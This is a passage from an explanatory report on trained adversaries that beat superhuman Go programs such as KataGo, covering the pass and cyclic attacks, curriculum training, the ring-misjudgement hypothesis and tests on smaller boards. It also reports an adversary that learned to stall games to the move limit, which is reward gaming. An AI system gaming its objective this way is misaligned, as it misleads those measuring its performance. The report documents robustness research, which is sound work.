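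In an invented position, the adversary can play a solid move, A, or set a trap, B. α is 1, and the policy head gives each move a probability of 0.5. The search has counted three positions below A, with an average value of 0.20 (a 20% chance of winning). It has counted one position below B, with a value of 0.05, in which the victim defended against the trap. N is 5 because it includes the starting position.

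1. A scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.45, and B scores 0.05 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.55. The search tries B again because it has explored B less.
2. It is now the victim's turn. The victim's policy head gives a 10% chance of defending and a 90% chance of playing elsewhere. This time the draw is to play elsewhere.
3. The position is new, so the search adds it to the tree. The adversary's value head puts the chance of winning at 0.90, and the average for B rises to (0.05 + 0.90)/2 = 0.475.
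4. On the next walk, A scores about 0.48 and B about 0.85, so the search returns to B.

If those values hold, B is worth 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815 against this victim. Ordinary search would assume that the victim plays the defence, because that reply is worst for the adversary, so it would value B at about 0.05 and prefer A. The adversary needs a search that models this particular victim to find that the trap is an excellent move here, even though it would be a bad one against a good opponent.

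This simple version assumes that the victim plays straight from its policy head. A victim that searches might well find the defence. Wang and colleagues tested two more accurate versions:

| Version | Prediction of the victim's reply | Accuracy | Cost at each victim turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | A draw from the policy head | Close for a victim without search; underestimates one that searches | One network evaluation |
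| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does | Slightly better for a victim without search | Up to eight evaluations |
| A-MCTS-R | A complete new search from the victim's side | Exact at the victim's full visit count, apart from randomness in the search | As many evaluations as the victim has visits |

Against a victim that uses 4,096 visits per move, an adversary that uses 600 would need well over a million evaluations to choose one move with A-MCTS-R. The adversary was therefore trained with the version of A-MCTS that needs the least computation, although it models any victim that searches incorrectly.

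The inaccuracy of A-MCTS-S matters more for some adversaries than for others. The first adversary, which had trained only against KataGo without search, won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used A-MCTS-S and 88% when it used A-MCTS-R. When KataGo had 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with A-MCTS-R. A later adversary, trained against victims with far more search, did so well with A-MCTS-S that the full simulation in A-MCTS-R added nothing in tests up to 128 visits.

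Simulating the victim with fewer visits than it actually uses may be a good compromise. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the adversary had turned a won game into a loss against KataGo with a million visits. When the adversary simulated the victim with 10 visits, it found a winning move in two of the five positions. With 100 visits it found one in three positions, and with 100,000 in all five. Simulating 100 visits adds roughly 60,000 evaluations per move, which is small compared with the victim's million visits. Wang and colleagues also proposed training a separate network to predict the victim's moves, which would take little compute to run but would need the victim's weights as a starting point.

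Modeling the victim accurately therefore takes more compute the more the victim searches. In a small game, a program may play very well with little or no search, so an exact model of it would be practical. KataGo needs search to be superhuman on a full-size board, so an attacker has to approximate it. This is another reason to expect looser bounds on exploitability in larger games.

### Why the adversary starts against weaker victims

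A player with random weights loses every game to KataGo. If every game is a loss, the value head learns to predict a loss from every position, which gives the search no basis for choosing between moves. The policy head is trained to copy the search, so it then learns nothing useful.

KataGo's training code helps partly because it trains the network to predict more than the winner, including which player will own each point of the board. An adversary can therefore learn from keeping a corner even when it loses the game. Chess has no equally natural record of partial success, which may be why the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained made no progress against their stronger chess programs.

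The adversary is also trained on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish the checkpoints saved during its training, so an attacker can begin with an early, weak one. For their main adversary, Wang and colleagues started with a checkpoint whose network was as small as the adversary's, then moved through ten later ones up to the strongest, all without search. They then raised the strongest network's search visits from 2 to 131,072, mostly by doubling. The adversary advanced to the next victim when it won more than 50% of its games, or more than 75% once the victim used search.

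An older checkpoint plays worse overall but can be harder to beat with a particular attack. One attack worked on the strongest network and on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on the earliest checkpoint in the curriculum. A Go expert on the team studied the games and found that the earliest checkpoint didn't seem to detect the trap either. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones. The curriculum gets the adversary to the point where it sometimes wins, but the exploits it learns against early checkpoints may not work on later ones.

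Training stalls if the steps are too large. In one run by Tseng and colleagues, the adversary's win rate dropped sharply when they doubled the victim's visits from 4 to 8, and it learned almost nothing further, so they added steps at 5, 6 and 7 visits. In another run, the adversary won just 3% of games after moving from an intermediate version of its victim to the final version with 64 visits. Starting the final version at 4 visits worked better, and they suspect that doing so from the beginning would have saved 420 GPU-days.

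The late stages also take more computation, because the computation per game rises in proportion to the victim's visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that their main adversary used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training but played less than 2% as many games. Tseng and colleagues typically required a 90% win rate before moving beyond 512 visits, because improving further against a fast victim took less computation than switching early to a slow one.

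An attacker with no access to older checkpoints can adjust the victim's strength only by varying its search. That could be enough in a small game, where even a poor player sometimes wins by luck. In a large game, the victim may be too strong even without search, so a failed attack might reflect the lack of a weak enough starting opponent more than the victim's robustness.

### Telling an exploit from better play

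An opponent can also beat KataGo by being better at Go, which does not count as an attack. For example, Tseng and colleagues report that the original KataGo network won 66% of games against a version they had retrained to resist attacks, with 4,096 visits on each side. The retraining had slightly weakened the program's ordinary play.

Low training compute is one sign that an adversary relies on an exploit. The first adversary by Wang and colleagues took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's total, which is far too little to produce a superhuman player by any known method. Their main adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of a minimum estimate of KataGo's training compute. A later estimate by Tseng and colleagues lowers that share to 10%. At that level, compute alone is weaker evidence of an exploit, because a more efficient training method might produce a stronger player with a tenth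 of KataGo's compute.

Wang and colleagues tested for non-transitivity by looking for a weak third player who could beat their adversaries. A Go novice on the team beat both. The main adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The server test was a little unfair to the adversary, because it still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

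Adversaries can win without searching more than the victim. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of three adversaries that had used 600 visits against victims with 512. With 64 visits, the adversaries won between 55% and 91% of games, and with no search they still won between 13% and 29%.

An adversary can also exploit the training setup instead of the victim. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that learned to prolong games until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary could have learned to stall in lost positions that would score as wins. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%, and then as worse than any ordinary loss, which cut it to zero.

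Non-transitivity is harder to use as a test in small games. On a tiny board, even a weak program may learn to play well in the few lines its victim favours, so it can win without the victim making any strange misjudgement. If the game is strongly solved, though, no third player is needed, because the table of results shows which move lost the game.

### Unpredictable training

Wang and colleagues' main adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used a lot of search. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat KataGo without search but lost nearly every game when KataGo had 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps it had mostly switched to the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, so stopping the run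 at 300 million would have wrongly suggested that search protects KataGo.

Different starting points lead to different exploits. Wang and colleagues had given KataGo a fixed rule against passing too soon, to block their first adversary's exploit. When they started a new adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights, it learned to set up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. KataGo should pass in these positions, but the rule prevented it from passing. Without the rule, KataGo beat the new adversary.

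Training an adversary from the victim's weights seems to work worse than training it from scratch. When Tseng and colleagues tried it, the adversary's win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which time other runs had made clear progress. It might have risen with more training. A plausible explanation for the slow start is that a copy shares the victim's misjudgements, which is also a problem in self-play.

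More training doesn't guarantee a better attack. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries from the same starting point, one against KataGo's December 2023 network for 1,098 GPU-days and the other against its May 2024 network for 293. The adversary with less training was better even against the December network, winning 35% of games to the other's 27% when the victim had 65,536 visits. The researchers suspect that the longer-trained adversary had a slow curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

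Exploitability was hardest to measure for a version of KataGo retrained to resist attacks. Two new adversaries stalled against it, winning only 4% and 5% of games when it had 4,096 visits. Those results alone would suggest that it was fairly robust, but another adversary, the last in a long series trained against successive versions of that victim, won 59%. This adversary had also received far more training in total (7,337 GPU-days, compared with 1,401 and 2,434 for the other two), so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from its starting point.

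In a small game, an attacker can repeat the training dozens of times from different starting points and keep the best result. On a full-size Go board, one run can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, so attackers make few attempts per victim, and a single failure is weak evidence that the victim is robust. A researcher who compares board sizes using one run on each could easily mistake an unlucky run for an effect of size.

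### Searching for positions instead of training a player

Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an adversary. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. It searches for starting positions from which a fully trained player does badly. MADRID is a form of quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods that collect many different solutions instead of a single best one. They applied it to TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football and took 45 days to train on a large computing cluster.

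The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts starting positions by the cell the ball is in. For each cell, it keeps the most damaging starting position found so far for each of 51 reference players, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. In each round, it picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, and plays from the new position for up to 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000). The reference player takes one side against TiZero, and for comparison TiZero takes the same side against itself. A goal for that side counts as 1 and a goal against it as −1.

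The difference between the two results, averaged over four repetitions, estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much it loses by not playing better. If the reference player scores in all four repetitions, while TiZero scores in one and its other three end without a goal, the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The new position replaces the stored one if its estimated regret is higher.

From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference players. From the positions MADRID found, the reference players scored about 70% of the time, and in around 90% of those positions a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. In the worst cases, Samvelyan and colleagues saw TiZero pass to teammates who were clearly offside, shoot into its own goal, and fail to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball.

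This is a weaker attack than beating the victim from the start of a game, because TiZero might never let a real match reach these positions. The regret figures are therefore not lower bounds on its exploitability in a full match. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in Go, a position built by hand in which Black can force a win by following a simple rule. When KataGo plays both sides from there, Black loses 40% of the time. MADRID also keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, so some of its stored positions are probably there by luck.

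This method takes less compute than victim-play. It tests each position with only a few short games and needs neither the victim's network nor a curriculum, so a long game is much less of an obstacle. But it relies on small changes to a position having small effects, and on a simple description, such as the location of the ball, that sorts positions into meaningfully different kinds. Go doesn't obviously meet either condition, since moving one stone by one point can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

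## What did trained adversaries find in full-size Go?

Two groups of researchers trained adversaries that beat strong Go programs in full 19×19 games starting from an empty board. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own copies of AlphaZero, and Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. Some of the adversaries' wins depended on how computers score a finished game. The more important wins came from capturing large groups of stones that KataGo's network had rated as safe.

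### Capture, passing and scoring

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines of the board. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so a single move can capture dozens of stones.

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. Players call a group "dead" if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board.

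A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither player. White also gets a bonus, 6.5 points in the KataGo experiments, because Black moves first.

Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. The computer rules in the KataGo experiments remove a dead stone only if it lies inside territory that the other player would keep even by passing every turn. To remove any other dead stones, a player has to capture them before the game ends.

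### Attacks on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style programs. The value head of one learned to predict the final result of each game, as in the original AlphaZero. The value head of the other learned to predict the program's own estimate 25 steps later, and this program won about 77% of the games between them. When both programs searched with 800 visits per move, an exploiter won about 40% of games against the stronger program and about 20% against the weaker one.

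Developers often choose between two versions of a program by playing them against each other. Here, they would have chosen the version that lost more often to the exploiter. But this is only one pair of programs, and the exploiter was far from a best response, so a stronger exploiter might have beaten the other version more often.

Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won more often when they trained it with a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with a single visit per move and raising the number in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Their text reports results of "around 90%" without specifying how much search AlphaZero used. Wang and colleagues, citing the plot of the same experiment, put the exploiter's win rate at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The 65% figure is the safer one for the full program, and is still much higher than the 20%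 to 40% the exploiter achieved without a curriculum.

It isn't certain that this AlphaZero was superhuman, because it never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs with known results. Depending on the chain, the estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than the best human.

In an early version of the paper by Timbers and colleagues, the exploiter won by exploiting the scoring. It kept playing until the board was almost full, both sides passed, and the automatic count made it the winner. Human players would have removed its dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. AlphaZero's value head predicted a win until the end, and its policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search barely examined what followed a pass. Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero had seen such boards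 only at the start of self-play and had since forgotten that they lose. The main text of the later version doesn't describe how its exploiters won, so the same flaw may account for some of those wins.

### The pass attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues' first adversary also wins through the scoring. It takes a corner of the board and scatters a few stones through the rest, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes, as a person far ahead might. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

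In an invented example, the adversary has a corner worth 81 points and 20 dead stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo has 80 stones on the board and surrounds 180 empty points. Human players would remove the dead stones and give KataGo 280 points to 81. But if the dead stones stay on the board and every empty region in KataGo's area touches one of them, none of the 180 empty points count. KataGo then gets 80 points for its stones, while the adversary gets 101, from 81 for the corner and 20 for the dead stones.

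The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last stone in these games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although passing would lose the game by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%, so neural networks can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues think KataGo's network misjudged them because they look so different from the games it had trained on.

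An untrained opponent could sometimes exploit this flaw. Playing without search, a KataGo checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The trained adversary eventually did worse than the random opponent against this checkpoint, with its win rate falling to about 22% as it specialised in beating the newest network.

The pass attack no longer worked once KataGo had only a little search, at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also stopped it with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the adversary. The rule made little difference to KataGo's ordinary strength, as the modified program won about 46% of its games against the original.

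The pass attack exploits a scoring convention, and a human referee would have awarded these games to KataGo. Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo still lost under the rules it was configured to use. KataGo trained under many rule sets, with the current one given to the network as an input, and this set was at least as common as any other. Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass more like a human. Under those rules and settings, the network did make a mistake. But the attack wouldn't help anyone playing KataGo under ordinary human rules, and it doesn't reveal a weakness in how KataGo fights for territory or captures stones.

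### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It found a way to capture stones instead. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move:

1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo already put its own chance of winning above 90%.
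2. At move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board that a good player would consider dead. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo surrounded the small group, and its surrounding stones joined up into a closed ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo did not defend the ring.
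5. At move 189, the adversary closed the last way out. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin.
6. The adversary captured the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves after move 189, but KataGo had no way to recover.

People can easily avoid the trap. The small group inside the ring has few liberties, so the simplest defence is to capture it before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

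The scoring objection doesn't apply to this attack, because the ring's stones come off the board during play and KataGo loses under human rules too. The passing rule doesn't explain the losses either, since KataGo with 4,096 visits lost 95.7% of games with the rule and 97.3% without it.

The adversary also has obvious weaknesses. In each of ten games it lost, it created a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. It made some of these mistakes because it predicted KataGo's replies without accounting for KataGo's search. A more skilful adversary using the same strategy would presumably win more often.

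This adversary's training compute was first estimated at 14% of KataGo's and later at 10%. The percentage changed only because the estimate for KataGo rose from at least 15,881 GPU-days in the original paper to 21,681 in the later one. According to KataGo's records, an earlier stage of its training, which used 1.23 billion examples, took 6,730 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues got the original figure by scaling this up to the final network's 2.90 billion examples, assuming that each example took the same amount of compute. The later examples probably took more, because they came from larger networks that searched more.

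Much of the adversary's training came after it could beat a superhuman KataGo. A version trained for 1,206 GPU-days won 94% of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. Those GPU-days were 7.6% of KataGo's training compute by the original estimate and 5.6% by the later one.

### How much search helps

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move. The table gives the cyclic adversary's results against the original KataGo, without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

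| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, KataGo examined more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary and still lost most of the games. A single move with that much search takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two results are less certain than the others. Each comes from 50 games, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also split the search across many parallel threads to save time, and this makes KataGo somewhat weaker for a given number of visits.

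More search makes KataGo harder to beat, and in many positions it corrects KataGo's misjudgement of rings. The win rates alone don't establish this correction, because KataGo might instead be building fewer rings or playing moves that are harder for the adversary to predict. The Go expert therefore picked ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary. In each, KataGo had missed its last chance to win when searching with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

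The adversary can partly make up for this by setting its traps earlier. Wang and colleagues measured how many moves passed between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games that the earlier adversary won against KataGo with little search, and 8.4 moves in 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits.

Even a few extra moves before the capture can make the search much harder. Until a line of play reaches the capture or comes close to it, the search relies on a value head that rates the ring as safe, so it tends not to explore the moves that would expose the danger. Wang and colleagues tested this in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

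### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any training against them. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

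The other programs also misjudge rings, despite the adversary's low win rates against them. In a 2023 online discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, described entering ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. He suggests that the adversary did so much better against KataGo mainly because it had trained specifically to beat that program. Programs also tend to choose different moves, so some may spoil the trap without detecting it.

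People can carry out the attack more reliably than the adversary did against these other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, which was then the strongest program on the public Go server KGS.

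Pelrine beat JBXKata005 even after giving it nine handicap stones, free stones placed on the board before play begins. A professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any human or program. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

These wins show that the adversary had found a general plan rather than just memorised a sequence of moves that confused one network. Pelrine learned the plan and could adapt it to new positions without querying the program's network or playing it thousands of times. An attacker could study an open-source program and use the same plan against a private one.

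The cyclic adversary's plan works only against an opponent with the right weakness. A novice beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu thinks the problem comes from how KataGo's network learned to count liberties. The network is convolutional, so each layer updates every point using information from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant part of a group mostly has to travel one point per layer.

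A simple way to count liberties in such a network is to pass a running total along the group. Suppose a long group has four sections with 2, 1, 0 and 3 liberties. The first section passes on 2, the second adds 1 to make 3, the third adds nothing, and the fourth adds 3, giving the correct total of 6.

If the group forms a ring, the fourth section connects back to the first. The first section then receives a total of 6, adds its own 2 liberties again and passes on 8. The total reaches 12 after a second trip around the ring and 18 after a third, so a group close to capture could look very safe. To avoid the error, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

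Training rarely rewards the network for learning that harder method, because the simple one almost always works. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It didn't matter whether most of the ring's liberties were on the inside or the outside. This answers the objection that KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group, because it solves them only when there is no large ring. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation but allowed that the details could be wrong.

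Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the problem inside the network by comparing its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, in pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. One position in each pair had a complete ring and the other didn't, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. In layer 26 of about 40, a few of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board within a layer) changed strongly across the whole board. When the ring was already broken in both positions, moving a stone had no such effect on those channels.

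The same channels changed when KataGo's developers retrained the network on ring positions. This links them to the misjudgement, but they may not be its source, since the retrained network began to differ clearly from the old one around layer 21. The comparison shows only that some of the network's channels respond to rings even when a ring makes no difference to the game, not that the network counts liberties more than once.

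The least certain part of Wu's explanation is the role of convolutions. Wu said he had no idea whether a different network would do better. Tseng and colleagues later found the same weakness in a Go program built on a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on passing information between neighbouring points. A shortage of large rings in self-play could explain the failure in both types of network. If that is the main cause, the number of possible Go positions matters less than how rarely ordinary play produces the ones that expose the mistake.

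## What happens when the same game is played on a smaller board?

Shrinking the board removes almost all of the possible positions but leaves the rules unchanged, so playing on smaller boards can test how much the number of positions matters. The adversaries that beat KataGo on the full board had also trained on every square board from 7×7 upwards, so the researchers could test them on those sizes too.

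### Where the attacks stop working

Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic adversary against KataGo with 8,192 visits per move. The adversary built its ring and won only on boards of 12×12 and larger. Tseng and colleagues ran the same test on later adversaries, each against the victim it had trained to beat. The table gives the smallest board on which each adversary won with its characteristic trick.

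| Adversary | Victim | Victim's visits | Smallest board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary | Original KataGo network | 8,192 | 12×12 |
| Gift adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 11×11 |
| Small-ring adversary | KataGo retrained to resist attacks | 512 | 11×11 |
| Long-ring adversary | KataGo retrained to resist attacks | 512 | 15×15 |
| Transformer's adversary (cyclic) | Go program built on a vision transformer | 512 | 13×13 |
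| Pass adversary | Original KataGo network | 1 (no search) | 7×7, the smallest tested |

The gift adversary lures KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the repetition rule stops it from recapturing. The small-ring and long-ring adversaries both use the cyclic attack.

Those two adversaries faced the same victim with the same amount of search, so the gap between 11×11 and 15×15 is due entirely to the adversaries. A researcher who had trained only the long-ring adversary would have concluded that the retrained KataGo was safe on 14×14. The small-ring adversary had received about five times as much training in total, which may be why it did better. Each size in the last column is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest board where the victim is vulnerable, since an adversary that nobody has trained may beat it on smaller ones.

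Tseng and colleagues' adversaries also won games on 7×7 and 8×8, but these wins aren't evidence of a weakness. Wang and colleagues had set White's bonus for moving second at 8.5 points on 7×7 and 9.5 on 8×8. According to estimates on KataGo's opening-book site, perfect play gives Black a lead of 9 points on 7×7 and 10 on 8×8, before the bonus. Black should therefore win by half a point on either board, and Black wins every game when KataGo plays itself, so a loss as White doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable. The games also looked like ordinary Go, with no rings or gifts.

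The bonus can't be the whole explanation. The site puts Black's lead on 9×9 at 7 points, and the bonus there was 6.5, so Black should win on 9×9 too, but Tseng and colleagues report ordinary wins only on 7×7 and 8×8. They suggest that these boards are small enough for an adversary to learn to play competently in the lines its victim favours. This is harder on 9×9. The original adversary was also at a disadvantage there because a configuration error had swapped the 8×8 and 9×9 bonuses during its training, so it practised 9×9 with a bonus that favoured White.

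### Is it the size of the game tree?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that shrinking the game tree should generally make defence easier, though they acknowledge that more training on small boards might have uncovered attacks there. Apart from those for the pass adversary, the results in the table fit their conclusion, but they also fit several other explanations.

The pass adversary won on every board, from 7×7 to 19×19. It relies on KataGo misjudging when to pass, which can happen on a board of any size, and the network made this mistake even on small boards, which have far fewer positions. KataGo was playing without search, though, and even a little search defeats the pass attack on the full board, so this result is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength.

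A ring also needs space. Tseng and colleagues mapped the captured rings and found that one later adversary's rings fill roughly a 6×6 square, much like the original adversary's. If the attacker's stones enclose such a ring, the whole structure covers an 8×8 block, which is 18% of a 19×19 board, 44% of a 12×12 board and 79% of a 9×9 board. The attacker also needs safe groups outside the ring. The board sizes at which the three attacks on KataGo start to work fit this explanation. The adversary with a small, nearly minimal group inside its ring starts winning at 11×11, the original at 12×12, and the one that builds long, stretched rings at 15×15. If lack of space is the reason the attacks fail on smaller boards, those boards protect KataGo from this kind of attack but may not protect it from others.

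The gift attack needs no ring but also stops at 11×11, so space for a ring can't explain every row, and search may matter more here. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the gift attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to offer the stones but not enough to see what happens next. With 512 visits spread over 361 points, the search may miss a danger only a few moves away. A 9×9 board has 81 points, so more of the search should reach the critical moves. This would be a real effect of game size, but it would depend on the search budget, because holding visits constant across boards effectively gives the victim a stronger search on the smaller ones.

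The adversaries also trained little on small boards. In the later experiments, 53.6% of training games were on 19×19 and 5.7% were on the four sizes from 7×7 to 10×10 combined. The original adversary played 35% of its games on 19×19 and 8% on those four sizes. No one trained an adversary for small boards alone. The original adversary still won on 12×12, where it played only 4% of its games, probably by using an attack it had learned on larger boards. The adversaries would have had little chance to find an exploit that works only on 9×9.

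Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on whether the attacker's effort is measured relative to KataGo's or in absolute terms. The later adversaries trained on the same mix of board sizes as KataGo's own recent training, so KataGo had also played few of its games on small boards. The attacker's effort was therefore roughly the same at every size relative to KataGo's, although it was far smaller on 9×9 than on 19×19 in absolute terms.

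The best evidence that the transformer-based program still misjudges rings on small boards is a position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand. On an 11×11 board, White has a ring of stones that Black can capture to win. With 512 visits, the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. The transformer's adversary won with its cyclic attack only on boards of 13×13 and larger, so the program can have the weakness on a board where that attack fails.

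Search corrected the mistake quickly. With 2,048 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning from the original position at only 6.5%. This is a single artificial position, and nobody has shown that an attacker could reach a similar one from an empty 11×11 board. Still, the result suggests that an attacker has less room on a small board to create threats too deep for the search to find.

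Tseng and colleagues also use the small-board results to argue that their 16-layer transformer isn't simply too shallow to relate distant parts of the board. If it were, it should have been less vulnerable on small boards, where everything is closer together, but it remained highly vulnerable on 13×13.

### How close is KataGo to perfect play on small boards?

A player that never makes a losing mistake can't be exploited, so KataGo might resist attacks on small boards because it plays them almost perfectly. Its opening books give some idea of how close to perfect its play is. To build one, KataGo searches a position for its preferred move, adds that move to the book, then searches again with that move banned, so the search has to examine moves it would normally neglect. This process repeats many thousands of times.

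On 7×7, KataGo's evaluations of the main lines in the first five to seven moves hardly changed while its opening book grew fiftyfold. According to KataGo's site, a program that followed the book and then finished the game with a strong search might be close to unbeatable. On 8×8, the evaluations of several important openings reversed as the book grew. On 9×9, some moves have an uncertain result as early as the second turn. A revision in February 2026 made the 9×9 books about 70% larger and changed some lines from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse, several moves into the game.

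These books are stronger than KataGo playing in real time, and on 9×9 the difference was large. When the developers began the 9×9 books in early 2023, the ordinary network evaluated many important lines incorrectly. They trained it further on only 9×9 games for about three months, using a few powerful home graphics cards, which made it far stronger at 9×9.

Near-perfect play may therefore explain why the tricks fail on 7×7 and perhaps 8×8, but it is a poor explanation for 9×9 and 10×10. The ordinary network made mistakes on 9×9 that a modest amount of extra training could correct. An opponent using the specialised network would presumably win games that the ordinary one should have won, which would make ordinary KataGo exploitable on 9×9 in the exact sense. But that opponent would win by playing better, not by an attack. The missing experiment is to train an adversary on 9×9 alone. This should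 take far less computation than the full-board attacks, because games are shorter and each network evaluation requires fewer operations.

None of the boards in the attack experiments has been solved yet, since even 7×7 has 49 points and the largest solved boards have 30. On one of those, the 5×6 board, Kharma and Schintke proved in October 2026 that Black wins by 4 points, which matches the value assumed in KataGo's book for that board. The match is reassuring but isn't an independent test, because an older proof under simpler repetition rules had already given the same value. The proofs grow about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. If that rate continues beyond 6×6, a proof for 7×7 would take thousands of years on their machine.

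Full-size boards allow exact tests in certain endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses puzzles in which permanently safe stones divide the board into small, separate areas. A solver can work out each area exactly and combine the results, even when the full solution takes more than 60 moves. In the 22 original puzzles, White can win by half a point, so a slightly inferior move often loses.

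KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of these puzzles without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. More search helped at first, but the success rate fell as Husna and Müller raised the limit towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move. After about 25,600 visits, nearly all its search was going into a losing move.

They also let KataGo play out won endgames against the exact solver. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games from one set of positions and in all games from an easier set. The solver plays perfectly but doesn't look for KataGo's particular weaknesses, so a trained adversary might do better from the same positions. The 90.8% figure covers only play from chosen positions, so it doesn't bound exploitability over a whole game, but it does show that a small remaining game doesn't guarantee accurate play. According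 to Husna and Müller, the network hasn't learned the relative values of similar moves in long, narrow corridors, and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

### Playing strength by board size in Hex

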